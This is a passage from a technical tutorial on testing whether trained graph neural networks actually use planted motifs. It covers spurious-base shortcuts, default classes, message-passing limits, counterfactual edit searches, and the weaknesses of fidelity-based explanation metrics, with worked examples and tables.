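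The score of 33.61% is also ambiguous, because a classifier that relies on the base graph and random guessing would both score about that. The errors are more informative than the total score, because a classifier that relies on the base graph would label most houses on ladders "cycle" and most houses on wheels "crane".

DIR and GSAT both improved on standard training of Wu and colleagues' network, but switching to PNA helped more than either method. At $b = 0.9$, PNA with standard training scored 61.40%, and fine-tuning it with GSAT added only 0.09 points. Miao and colleagues describe PNA's strong performance as unexpected.

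The newest results in the table come from *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from GSAT and feeds its edge scores back into the network for a second round of scoring. It then multiplies the new scores by the old ones, so an edge's score can never rise. The method had the best accuracy in the table at $b = 0.7$, but at $b = 0.9$, the most biased version, it was about two points worse than PNA with standard training.

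A high-quality explanation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. At $b = 0.9$, Cai and colleagues' fine-tuned GIN scored a random motif edge above a random base edge about 80% of the time, but classified only 42.47% of graphs correctly. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can pick out the right subgraph while the rest of the graph still influences its prediction.

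Results on GOOD-Motif depend on the type of change. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that its method, LECI, was the only one to come close to 92.09% on unseen base graphs. It also reports that methods that search for a subgraph are more sensitive to changes in graph size than ordinary GNNs are.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable because the datasets sometimes differ. For example, *Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) uses a rebuilt Spurious-Motif with 3,000 training graphs instead of 9,000.

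### Three kinds of pair

Suppose the clean graph is a house motif attached to a tree base. The experimenter can change the motif, the base or both. The effect on the network's output depends on which parts of the graph the network uses. A motif reader is a network whose output depends only on the motif, and a base reader is one whose output depends only on the base.

In the example below, the motif reader adds 5 to the score of the class that matches the motif, and the base reader adds 5 to the score of the class that usually goes with the base. The mixed model adds 3 for the motif and 2 for the base. Each entry is the score for "house" minus the score for "cycle", so a positive number favours "house".

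| Graph | Change | Correct label | Motif reader | Base reader | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House on tree | None (clean) | House | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Cycle on tree | Motif only | Cycle | −5 | +5 | −1 |
| House on ladder | Base only | House | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Cycle on ladder | Both | Cycle | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The mixed model labels all of these graphs correctly, so its accuracy is the same as the motif reader's. Only the scores show that it also uses the base. Changing the motif moves its score difference by 6, and changing the base moves it by 4.

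These two effects add up to the 10-point change from editing both, but that need not happen. A network might add 5 to "house" only when a house and a tree occur together. Either edit alone would then remove the whole 5 points, and it would make no sense to credit part of the effect to the motif and part to the base. If $D$ is the score difference, the experimenter can check for this with

$$I = D(\text{house, tree}) - D(\text{cycle, tree}) - D(\text{house, ladder}) + D(\text{cycle, ladder})$$

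This is 0 for all three models in the table and 5 for the network that needs the combination.

Changing both the motif and the base to another usual pair is the least informative edit, since all three models switch to "cycle". Putting a cycle on a wheel is better because a model that relies on the motif predicts "cycle", one that relies on the base predicts "crane", and one that responds to neither change still predicts "house".

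### Making the base swap

To change the base and keep the motif, the experimenter copies the motif's nodes and edges, then attaches the copy to a new base through the same motif node. Only the motif nodes then have exact counterparts in both graphs, so patching can copy their activations or the pooled vector for the whole graph, but not the activations of individual base nodes. Changing only the motif keeps all base nodes matched, but the one-edge change from house to ring works only if the dataset's cycles have five nodes.

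The attachment point matters because messages from the base soon reach the motif. Nodes in a balanced binary tree other than the root and leaves, nodes away from the ends of a ladder, and nodes on the rim of a wheel all have degree 3. If the motif always attaches to one of these, the toy network from the earlier sections gives the motif nodes the same values on all three bases after two layers. Attaching to the centre of a wheel would change the values much sooner, because that node has many neighbours.

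Azzolin and colleagues test explanations with a similar swap, replacing everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. Their swap keeps whatever the network marked as important, whereas a planted-motif pair keeps the part that determines the label.

Some datasets complicate these edits. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) includes a version of Spurious-Motif with two label-determining motifs per graph, so changing one leaves evidence for the original label. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which the shortcut is the arrangement of several copies of a motif, such as a line or ring of houses, so there is no separate base to swap.

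### When the named cue is not the only one

A base swap also changes the edge count. A house on a 15-node tree gives a graph with 20 nodes and 21 edges, while the same house on a 16-node ladder gives 21 nodes and 29 edges. If the output changes after the base swap, the network may be using average degree rather than the shape of the ladder. A double edge swap within the ladder can help separate these explanations, since it breaks up the regular pattern of rungs but preserves every degree. If the output doesn't change after the edge swap, that would suggest the network was using degrees.

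A network that ignores the type of base isn't necessarily using the motif, because it could be using the graph's size instead. The GOOD-Motif versions that link size to the label are designed to reveal this. The experimenter can test for reliance on size by growing the base from a 15-node tree to a 31-node tree while keeping the house. Both sizes should fall within the training range.

If the network has trained only on trees, ladders and wheels, swapping in a path could also change the output simply because the path is new. In *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026) found that energy scores on GOOD-Motif were higher for unseen bases and for larger graphs than for training graphs. The energy score rises when all of a network's class scores are low.

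### Choosing the bias and the pairs

A high bias strengthens the shortcut but leaves few crossed graphs to learn from. At $b = 0.9$, each crossed combination makes up only 1.7% of the Spurious-Motif training set. GOOD-Motif's concept shift in base type has 12,600 training graphs, so an average link of 97% leaves about 378 crossed graphs, or 63 per combination if they are evenly spread. If a graph has a house on a tree, changing only its motif or only its base always turns a common combination into a rare one.

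The experimenter can avoid this imbalance by using two equally rare graphs. A house on a wheel and a cycle on a wheel each occur about 150 times at $b = 0.9$, and the wheel favours neither class. In the example above, the motif reader's score difference goes from +5 to −5, the mixed model's from +3 to −3, and the base reader's stays at 0. A crane on a tree and a crane on a ladder also form such a pair, but isolate the effect of the base. The motif reader's score difference stays at 0, the mixed model's goes from +2 to −2, and the base reader's from +5 to −5.

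At $b = 1$ there are no crossed graphs, so the motif rule and the base rule fit the training data equally well. If the bias is low, the network may learn the motif, leaving no shortcut for the experiment to detect. Training networks at several values of $b$ is therefore worthwhile. Another network, trained on graphs whose labels follow the base while the motifs vary at random, can serve as an example of a network known not to use the motif.

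Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on validation graphs with no link between base and label, which favours networks that use the motif. To study a network that has learned the shortcut of predicting the label from the base, an experimenter should validate on graphs with the same bias as the training set.

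## Testing whether the trained model uses the motif

Even without a deliberate shortcut in the data, a trained network may reach the right labels by a rule the experimenter never considered. Fontanesi and colleagues' recursive network, for instance, scored perfectly while apparently using node degrees. Experimenters should therefore test each trained network separately before patching it.

### Why a good explanation can miss the motif

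Researchers often score an explanation by its overlap with the planted motif. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected to how researchers do this. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises the pitfalls that Faber et al. identified.

One pitfall is a default class, which a network predicts whenever it fails to detect the other class's motif. Another is redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough to get the label right, the network doesn't need the rest, and an accurate explanation will leave it out. A poorly performing network may also not use the motif at all, and some architectures force a network to process other parts of the graph. In all these cases, a good explanation gets a low score.

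A poor explanation can also get a high score, because a trivial method can match the motif without examining the trained model. Such a method might mark a node's nearest neighbours, or rank nodes by PageRank, a measure of how well connected they are. According to the same review, *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines like these almost always beat more sophisticated methods on the early synthetic datasets.

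Faber and colleagues built three replacement datasets: Infection, Community and Saturation. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.InfectionDataset* generates a task like Infection, in which the network predicts the length of the shortest path from each node to an infected one. If there is only one shortest path, every edge on it is necessary, because deleting any of them lengthens the distance or cuts the node off. Marking the node's nearest neighbours recovers only the end of the path. Nodes with no infected node in range still form a default class, since they have no path to mark.

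Saturation tests negative evidence, meaning parts of the graph that lower the score of the predicted class.

For this comparison, *GraphFramEx* lists five explanation methods and network accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, the two methods designed for graphs, performed poorly. The general-purpose methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results, and no method did well on all three datasets.

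GNNExplainer also failed to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows why. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. An edge's weight goes to 1 if increasing it always raises the predicted class's score, and to 0 if increasing it always lowers the score. An irrelevant edge also ends near 0, because the method penalises large explanations. Running the method again with the other class as its target solves this, because the negative evidence then becomes positive.

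Better datasets help researchers compare explanation methods, but they don't show what a particular network trained on BA-2Motifs computes. To find that out, the experimenter has to edit graphs and observe the network's output.

### Default classes

A two-class network needs only one detector. Its prediction depends on $D$, the score for "house" minus the score for "ring", and a constant in the last layer can stand in for the missing detector. Suppose $x_H$ is 1 if the network detects a house and 0 otherwise, and $x_R$ does the same for a ring. Three different networks could compute

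$$D_1 = 10x_H - 5, \qquad D_2 = 5 - 10x_R, \qquad D_3 = 5x_H - 5x_R$$

The first model detects only houses, the second only rings, and the third both. All three output +5 for a graph with a house and −5 for a graph with a ring, so measuring accuracy or swapping one motif for the other can't distinguish them. On a graph with neither motif, they output −5, +5 and 0, respectively.

The pairs that expose a default class therefore replace each motif with something that is neither a house nor a ring. In the worked BA-2Motifs graph, deleting s1–s2 and b1–b2 from the house leaves a tree of 25 nodes, and deleting b1–b2 from the ring leaves the same tree. The label rule has no class for this tree, but the test examines what the network computes, not whether its prediction is right, so the missing label doesn't matter.

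The experimenter should compare the changes in $D$ as well as the labels, because the tree can have only one predicted label, so one of the two pairs keeps its label in any network. In the house-only network, $D$ changes by 10 when the house is removed and by 0 when the ring is removed. In the network with both detectors, it changes by 5 each time.

The tree also has fewer edges than either original, so a network that counts edges would predict "ring" for it, as would a network that detects only the house. Two graphs from earlier sections distinguish these rules: the house rewired into K(2,3), which keeps all 26 edges, and the ring graph with an extra base edge that closes a triangle.

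The table shows what five simple rules would predict. Two of them use only part of the house, either the triangle or the square. On a tree base, either part is enough to identify a house, because nothing else in the training graphs contains a triangle or a square.

| Graph | Edges | House detector | Ring detector | Triangle detector | Square detector | Edge counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
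| House | 26 | House | House | House | House | House |
| Ring | 25 | Ring | Ring | Ring | Ring | Ring |
| Tree only | 24 | Ring | House | Ring | Ring | Ring |
| K(2,3) | 26 | Ring | House | Ring | House | House |
| Ring, with a triangle in the base | 26 | Ring | Ring | House | Ring | House |

All five rules classify the original dataset perfectly, but each gives a different pattern on the last three rows. A real network may mix several rules, so it is best to make these edits on many base graphs and record $D$ each time.

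If a network detects only the house and predicts "ring" by default, none of its activations represent "ring". Patching activations from a ring graph into a house graph can still change the prediction to "ring", but only by erasing the house signal.

### Finding the part that is enough

Another way to detect redundant evidence is to keep part of the motif, delete everything else and check how confident the network remains. A common measure of confidence is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

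$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two classes, the entropy $H$ is 1 bit when both have probability 0.5 and approaches 0 as one probability approaches 1. Suppose a network gives the class "house" a probability of 0.95 when its input is the whole house and 0.99 when its input is only the triangle. The entropies are 0.29 and 0.08 bits, so the network is more confident with the triangle alone, even though the ground-truth mask marks the whole house.

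GNNExplainer would then favour the triangle. As He, Rafiey and colleagues explain, it looks for the subgraph that carries the most information about the network's prediction, in practice one that reproduces the prediction with few edges. The triangle would describe the network correctly but miss three of the six edges in the mask.

Entropy has two drawbacks as a test. It is 0.29 bits whether the network gives "house" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, so the experimenter must also check the label. Cutting a part out of the motif also changes the degrees of the nodes at the part's boundary. An upper corner has degree 3 in a house but degree 2 in a lone triangle, so a drop in confidence may come from the changed degree rather than the missing walls.

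Some explanation methods give each edge a fractional weight, and the experimenter turns these weights into a subgraph by keeping only the edges above a threshold. This step can change the network's prediction. Suppose a node has one edge with a weight of 0.9 and ten with weights of 0.4, all its neighbours hold the value 1, and the network predicts "house" when the weighted sum is above 3. With the fractional weights, the sum is 4.9 and the network predicts "house". A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first edge, at full strength, so the sum falls to 1 and the network no longer predicts "house". The experimenter should therefore run the network on the final subgraph as well as on the weighted version.

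The choice of score also matters when comparing an explanation with the mask. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) reports that in BA-Shapes, the part of the graph that can influence a node under a three-layer network contains 1,106 edges on average. A house accounts for six of them. Suppose an explanation ranks 50 base edges first, then the six house edges, then about 1,050 other base edges. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random motif edge outranks a random base edge, is about 0.95. Average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, is only 0.06 because base edges fill the top 50 places. When the motif is a tiny share of the graph, precision and recall better indicate whether an explanation has found it.

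### A limit on what any message-passing network can detect

No test can show that a network detects something its architecture prevents it from detecting. For example, a GNN trained on Tree-Cycles cannot detect that the planted cycles have six nodes.

Take two planted cycles, c1–c2–c3–c4–c5–c6–c1 and d1–d2–d3–d4–d5–d6–d1. Each has a single edge to the tree, at c1 and d1, and no noise edges. A double edge swap replaces c3–c4 and d3–d4 with c3–d4 and d3–c4. The two six-node cycles become one twelve-node cycle:

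c1–c2–c3–d4–d5–d6–d1–d2–d3–c4–c5–c6–c1

Assume that all nodes have the same input features and that the tree looks the same around both attachment points. Each node in the first cycle then has the same vector as its counterpart in the second, at every layer. The following argument shows that the swap changes no activation anywhere in the graph:

1. At layer 0, every node has the same features as before.
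2. Suppose every node's vector at layer $k-1$ is the same in both graphs. Only c3, c4, d3 and d4 have new neighbours. Node c3 has lost c4 and gained d4, but those two nodes have equal vectors, so c3 receives the same collection of vectors as before. The same is true of the other three.
3. Each node therefore combines the same inputs and gets the same vector at layer $k$. By repeating this step, the argument covers every layer.

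The argument holds for any weights, any number of layers, and sum, mean or maximum aggregation. It also applies to GCNs, which weight messages by degree, because the swap preserves all degrees. Pooling the node vectors can't recover the difference, since the vectors are all the same.

For a three-layer network, the tree around the cycles doesn't need to match, because the argument uses the vectors of c3, c4, d3 and d4 only up to layer 2. Up to that layer, they depend only on nodes within two steps, all of which are in the cycles, and c1 and d1 both have degree 3.

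This is a case of a general limit that Xu and colleagues proved for message-passing GNNs, using the Weisfeiler–Leman test. The test compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours of each colour it has. If the number of nodes of any colour ever differs between the graphs, they are not isomorphic; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. A GNN layer has access to the same information as one round of colouring, so a GNN can't distinguish graphs that the test can't.

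In the example, the first round separates c1 from the other cycle nodes because c1 has degree 3. The second separates c2 and c6, which are next to c1, and the third separates c3 and c5 from c4. The colours around the six-node cycle are then 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, and the same sequence occurs twice around the twelve-node cycle.

A similar swap works on houses in BA-Shapes. Suppose two houses each have one attaching edge, at the upper corner s1, and no noise edges. Primes mark the second house's nodes. Replacing r–s2 and r′–s2′ with r–s2′ and r′–s2 removes both triangles, so neither house remains. A three-layer GIN still computes the same vector for every node, so it still labels r as the top of a house if it did so before. The same is true of a three-layer GCN if the two base nodes next to the houses have equal degrees. Even a network with perfect accuracy on BA-Shapes therefore can't tell whether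 a top node belongs to a complete house, because it responds to patterns of neighbours that houses usually produce.

Despite these limits, a GNN can tell a house from a ring in BA-2Motifs because nodes in the two motifs have different degrees. But the limits restrict what an experimenter can conclude about the network's mechanism. For example, a message-passing GNN with uniform features can't detect six-node cycles. It would need extra information, such as unique node identifiers or a feature that counts cycles.

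The twelve-cycle pair also tests the patching code. Every activation is the same in both runs, so patching any of them should not change the output. If it does, the code has matched the wrong nodes or contains some other error.

### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the prediction

All the tests so far start from a rule that the experimenter has thought of. A search for the smallest edit anywhere in the graph that changes the prediction can reveal other rules.

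CF-GNNExplainer, the method by Lucic and colleagues, searches for edges to delete near a node. The trained network's weights stay fixed while the method adjusts a score for each edge. It repeats four steps:

1. Pass each edge's score through a sigmoid function, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and delete the edges whose value is below 0.5.
2. Run the network on the remaining graph.
3. If the predicted class has changed, save the edit if it deletes no more edges than the best one so far.
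4. Adjust the scores to reduce a loss.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ pushes the network away from its original prediction and is zero once the prediction changes. $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ is the number of deleted edges, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the search penalises large edits. Lucic and colleagues used 500 repetitions and a $\beta$ of 0.5.

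The method was tested on three-layer GCNs with at least 87% accuracy. Each cell in the table below gives three figures: the share of predictions that changed, the average number of deleted edges, and the share of edits that stayed entirely inside the motif. The last figure covers only nodes that the network originally classified as part of a motif.

| Deleted edges | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
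|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by CF-GNNExplainer | 79%; 2.09; 94% | 93%; 1.47; 96% | 61%; 2.39; 96% |
| Smallest successful random set | 100%; 4.70; 63% | 100%; 9.06; 77% | 100%; 503.31; 17% |
| All edges among the node and its neighbours | 54%; 2.11; none | 39%; 2.27; none | 79%; 10.56; 99% |
| GNNExplainer's top edges, as many as the motif has | 45%; 6; 46% | 65%; 11.83; 74% | 18%; 6; 24% |

CF-GNNExplainer made small edits that nearly always stayed inside the motif. Random edits can also score well on this measure, because many of the edges near a motif node belong to its motif. In Tree-Grid, random sets were entirely inside the motif 77% of the time, even though they averaged nine edges.

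The third row also helps show what these networks had learned. Deleting all edges around a node isolates it, and with uniform features every isolated node has the same vector, so the network must give them all the same label. In Tree-Cycles, 54% of predictions changed, but none were for nodes the network had originally labeled "in a cycle". The network must therefore have labeled isolated nodes "in a cycle", the same label it had originally given the other 46% of nodes.

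The arithmetic of a GCN may explain this. If every node starts at 1 and each layer only takes the normalised sum over a node and its neighbours, an isolated node stays at 1. So does every node in a free-standing ring of any length, since it receives a third from itself and a third from each neighbour. In a planted six-node cycle, the node opposite the attachment is still at 0.99 after three layers. The network therefore computes almost the same value for an isolated node as for a node in a cycle.

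These figures also cast doubt on many of CF-GNNExplainer's edits. It changed 79% of the predictions in Tree-Cycles, but only 46% of nodes were originally labelled "in a cycle". At least 33% of all nodes must therefore have changed from "not in a cycle" to "in a cycle". Deleting edges can't create a cycle, so the label rule can't explain those changes. By the same calculation, at least 32% of nodes in Tree-Grid changed from "not in a grid" to "in a grid". The accuracy of 94% to 96% excludes these nodes.

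CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges, so it can't turn a ring into a house. It also handles only node classification. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents XPlore, which can also add edges and change node features. *ATEX-CF* (2026) combines deletions with additions chosen by methods for attacking GNNs. In its review of earlier work, *ATEX-CF* notes that additions help most where deletions fail to explain a prediction.

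On small graphs, the experimenter can try every edit. A 25-node graph allows 300 single edits, one for each pair of nodes. In Tree-Cycles, about 19 edges can influence a typical node, which gives 19 single deletions and 171 pairs of deletions. BA-Shapes has more than 600,000 pairs of deletions for a typical node, so a guided search is more useful there.

### Reading an edit that misses the motif

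Lucic and colleagues treat an edit outside the motif as an error. They use the high share of edits inside the motif as evidence that their method finds informative changes rather than adversarial ones, which are small changes meant to make a network give a wrong answer. But if the network relies on a cue in the base graph, an edit outside the motif may be the most informative result of the search.

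The experimenter first checks whether the edit is as small as possible by restoring the deleted edges one at a time. If the prediction stays changed after an edge is restored, the experimenter drops that deletion from the edit. The experimenter also checks $D$ for the clean graph. If $D$ was already close to zero, almost any edit could have changed the prediction, so this graph provides little evidence about the network's rule.

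The next step is to compare edge counts and degrees before and after the edit. In Tree-Cycles, for example, deleting one of a tree node's three edges leaves it with degree 2, like most cycle nodes. If the prediction changes to "in a cycle", degree is the obvious suspect. The experimenter can then test this idea on new graphs in two ways:

- Delete a different edge of the tree node, so that its degree still falls to 2. If the network uses degree, the prediction should usually change again.
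- Make a double edge swap involving the same edge, so that the degree stays at 3. The prediction should then usually stay the same.

If an edit changes the prediction on the original graph but similar edits to other graphs do not, the edit is probably adversarial or specific to that graph. Edits to the attaching edge need separate treatment because that edge is outside the mask, but editing it changes the degree of a motif node.

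### An acceptance test for a trained network

The checks below are ordered from the simplest failure to the hardest to interpret. Checking the code comes first because a programming error could look like any of the later failures. The open-ended search comes last because its results are easier to read once the experimenter has ruled out the known cues.

| Check | Expected result for a suitable network | What a failure means |
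|---|---|---|
| 1. Renumber the nodes, and make the twelve-cycle swap if the dataset is Tree-Cycles | The same outputs, apart from rounding | The code contains an error |
| 2. Measure accuracy on newly generated graphs, separately for each class | Close to 100% in every class | The network needs more training or a different architecture |
| 3. Test graphs in which the motif and a known cue disagree, such as a ring graph with 26 edges | The prediction follows the motif | The network uses the cue |
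| 4. Edit the motif, and make a matching control edit in the base | $D$ changes much more for the motif | The network reacts to edits in general |
| 5. Replace each class's motif with neither motif | $D$ moves by a similar amount for both classes | One class is a default |
| 6. Keep or break parts of the motif | Only the whole motif supports the prediction | The network uses part of the motif |
| 7. Search for the smallest edit that changes the prediction | Edits hit the motif far more often than random edits do | The network may use an unknown cue |

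The experimenter should set the pass marks before running the checks and use enough graphs for the results to be meaningful. If all 100 test pairs behave as expected, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

A network that fails any of checks 1 to 4 is unsuitable for experiments on the motif, at least until the experimenter fixes the cause. Failures at checks 5 and 6 are less serious. If the network treats one class as the default, the experimenter can still trace the motif that it does detect. If it uses only the triangle of a house, the experimenter can study and edit just the triangle. If the network fails check 7, the experimenter needs to repeat check 3 with the newly found cue in place of the old one.

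Two networks with the same architecture can learn different rules if they start from different weights. The test result therefore applies only to the trained weights tested, so the experimenter should save them and use them in the patching experiment.

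## Separating the loss of the motif from the strangeness of the edit

A trained network gives an output for any graph, including out-of-distribution graphs, which are unlike those in its training set. If a network trained on BA-2Motifs switches from "house" to "ring" when the experimenter rewires a house into K(2,3), the cause may be the loss of the house or the unfamiliar shape that replaced it. The same ambiguity affects most methods that test an explanation by editing the graph.

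How unfamiliar K(2,3) is depends partly on the network. In a two-layer sum network without node features, a node's vector depends only on its own degree and its neighbours' degrees. Every combination of degrees in K(2,3) can also occur in a random base tree, so only the mix of vectors is unusual. With more layers, a larger part of the tree has to match by chance, so matches are rarer.

A base graph with no motif causes a different problem. The one-layer toy network from earlier sections gives a total of 77 for a house graph, 75 for a ring graph and 73 for a 25-node tree. Suppose training sets the score difference between "house" and "ring" to $D = 5 \times (\text{total} - 76)$. Then $D$ is +5 for the house, −5 for the ring and −15 for the tree. The network favors "ring" more strongly for the tree, which has no ring, than for the ring graph, only because the tree lies further from the boundary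 than any training graph.

### How unfamiliar graphs distort fidelity

Fidelity measures score an explanation by deleting parts of the graph and recording the change in output. Let $S$ be the explanation, such as the motif's edges, and let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The two standard measures, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, examine in detail, are

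$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus S)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(G) - p_c(S)\right]$$

Fid+ is the drop in probability when the explanation $S$ is removed, so a high value suggests that the network needs $S$. Fid− is the drop when only $S$ is kept, so a value near zero suggests that $S$ is enough. *GraphFramEx* distinguishes versions of these measures based on the true label from versions based on the network's own prediction. Someone studying a network's mechanism needs the versions based on its prediction.

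Both measures run the network on graphs that may be unlike any it was trained on. The edge-counting network above shows what can go wrong. The table gives its results on BA-2Motifs graphs, with all 25 nodes kept in each. On the clean graphs, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99.

| Clean graph | Edit | Edges left | Probability of the original class | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
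| House | Delete the six motif edges | 20 | 0.00 | Fid+ = 0.99 |
| House | Keep only the six motif edges | 6 | 0.00 | Fid− = 0.99 |
| House | Delete six base edges | 20 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Ring | Delete the five motif edges | 20 | 1.00 | Fid+ = −0.01 |
| Ring | Keep only the five motif edges | 5 | 1.00 | Fid− = −0.01 |

The network detects neither the house nor the ring, although these scores suggest that the house is necessary but not sufficient and the ring is sufficient but not necessary. Deleting six base edges reveals the error, because it causes the same drop as deleting the house.

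Zheng and colleagues found similarly uninformative scores in a real GCN. For one BA-2Motifs graph, they compared the true motif with a misleading explanation that was at an edit distance of 10 and contained no information about the label. Their "robust" versions of the measures delete only some of the edges.

| Measure | Better score | True motif | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid+ | Higher | −0.012 | −0.010 |
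| Fid− | Lower | −0.036 | −0.052 |
| Robust Fid+ | Higher | 0.169 | 0.009 |
| Robust Fid− | Lower | 0.002 | 0.103 |

Deleting the whole motif barely changed the output, and Fid− favoured the misleading explanation. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar graphs. It could also happen if the network detected only rings and classified every other graph as a house by default. Neither deleting a house nor isolating it would then change the prediction. Deleting one of the house's six edges at random would create a ring one time in six, for an average drop of about 0.17, close to the robust Fid+ of 0.169.

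More recent work still uses fidelity, with caveats. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) treats the scores as a way to compare methods under the same procedure. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes that a low score may reflect poor generalisation to edited graphs, and relies mainly on agreement with trustworthy annotations. Such agreement doesn't help determine whether the network uses the annotated motif at all.

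### Deleting only some of the edges

Robust fidelity makes smaller edits so that the graphs stay closer to the training set. If $E_\alpha(X)$ is a random sample containing a share $\alpha$ of the edges in $X$, the measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(G) - p_c(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(G) - p_c(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\right]$$

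Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so robust Fid+ deletes about a tenth of the explanation, and robust Fid− deletes about a tenth of everything else. They averaged the results over 50 samples per graph.

To test the measures, they made explanations of varying quality by dropping some of the true motif's edges and adding edges from the rest of the graph. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the explanation's edit distance from the true motif. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−.

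| Network | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |

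The improvement is large, but the test assumes that the networks use the planted motifs. Zheng and colleagues infer this from the networks' high accuracy, but earlier sections showed that accuracy is unreliable evidence for it. The GIN on Tree-Grid had a test accuracy of 97%, yet all four measures ranked its explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. It may also have relied on something other than the whole grid.

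Partial deletion can still produce strange graphs. A BA-2Motifs graph with a house has 20 edges outside the motif, and robust Fid− deletes about two of them. Removing any one of these edges disconnects the graph, so deleting two leaves three pieces, while the recipe produces only connected graphs. A network that classifies by counting edges would also switch from "house" to "ring" if the graph lost any one edge, whether from the motif or the base.

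The share of deleted edges also needs tuning, because on Tree-Cycles the correlation for robust Fid+ had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2. The extra runs increased the time needed to score the true motifs in BA-2Motifs with a GCN from 3 seconds to 49, although Zheng and colleagues report that as few as 10 samples gave stable averages.

### Weighting graphs by how typical they are

Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, keep the strange graphs but give them less weight. Their measure, OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness), has four steps:

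1. Train a variational graph autoencoder on the original dataset. This is a network that compresses a graph into a vector for each node and tries to rebuild the edges from those vectors.
2. Keep the explanation fixed, and randomly add and delete edges in the rest of the graph.
3. Run the classifier on each edited graph. Give the graph a high weight if the autoencoder rebuilds it well and a low weight if it does not.
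4. Compare the weighted average of the predictions with the original prediction. The closer they are, the better the explanation.

Suppose a house graph has a probability of 0.95 for "house", and three edited copies have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The plain average of the copies is 0.68. If the third copy is atypical and the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.89, so most of the apparent drop from 0.95 came from the third copy.

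Fang and colleagues ranked six explanation methods by how much of the true motif each recovered, then checked whether each measure gave the same ranking. The reported scores match the share of the 15 pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, so a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Measure | BA3 | TR3 | Time per graph on BA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.11 ms |
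| Filling in the missing part with a generative model | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.73 ms |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.16 ms |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.84 ms |

BA3 and TR3 are planted-motif datasets. SimOAR drops OAR's autoencoder and limits the number of edits instead. Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR for most uses because it is faster and easier to inspect. On a large image dataset, training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's total time.

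The difference between OAR and ordinary removal on BA3 is four pairs out of 15, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. As with robust fidelity, the comparison treats the planted motif as the correct answer.

OAR's more basic limit here is that it changes only what lies outside the explanation, so it can show that the base doesn't matter but not that the motif does. If a network always predicted "house", every explanation would get a perfect score.

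The autoencoder is also a limited measure of how typical a graph is. Its encoder is a two-layer GCN, which cannot distinguish two planted six-node cycles from the single twelve-node cycle in the previous section, so the autoencoder gives both graphs the same weight.

### Retraining on edited graphs

Another approach is to make the edited graphs familiar by training on them. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, delete a share $t$ of the highest-ranked edges from every training and test graph. They then fine-tune the trained network on the reduced graphs and calculate

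$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removing the top share } t$$

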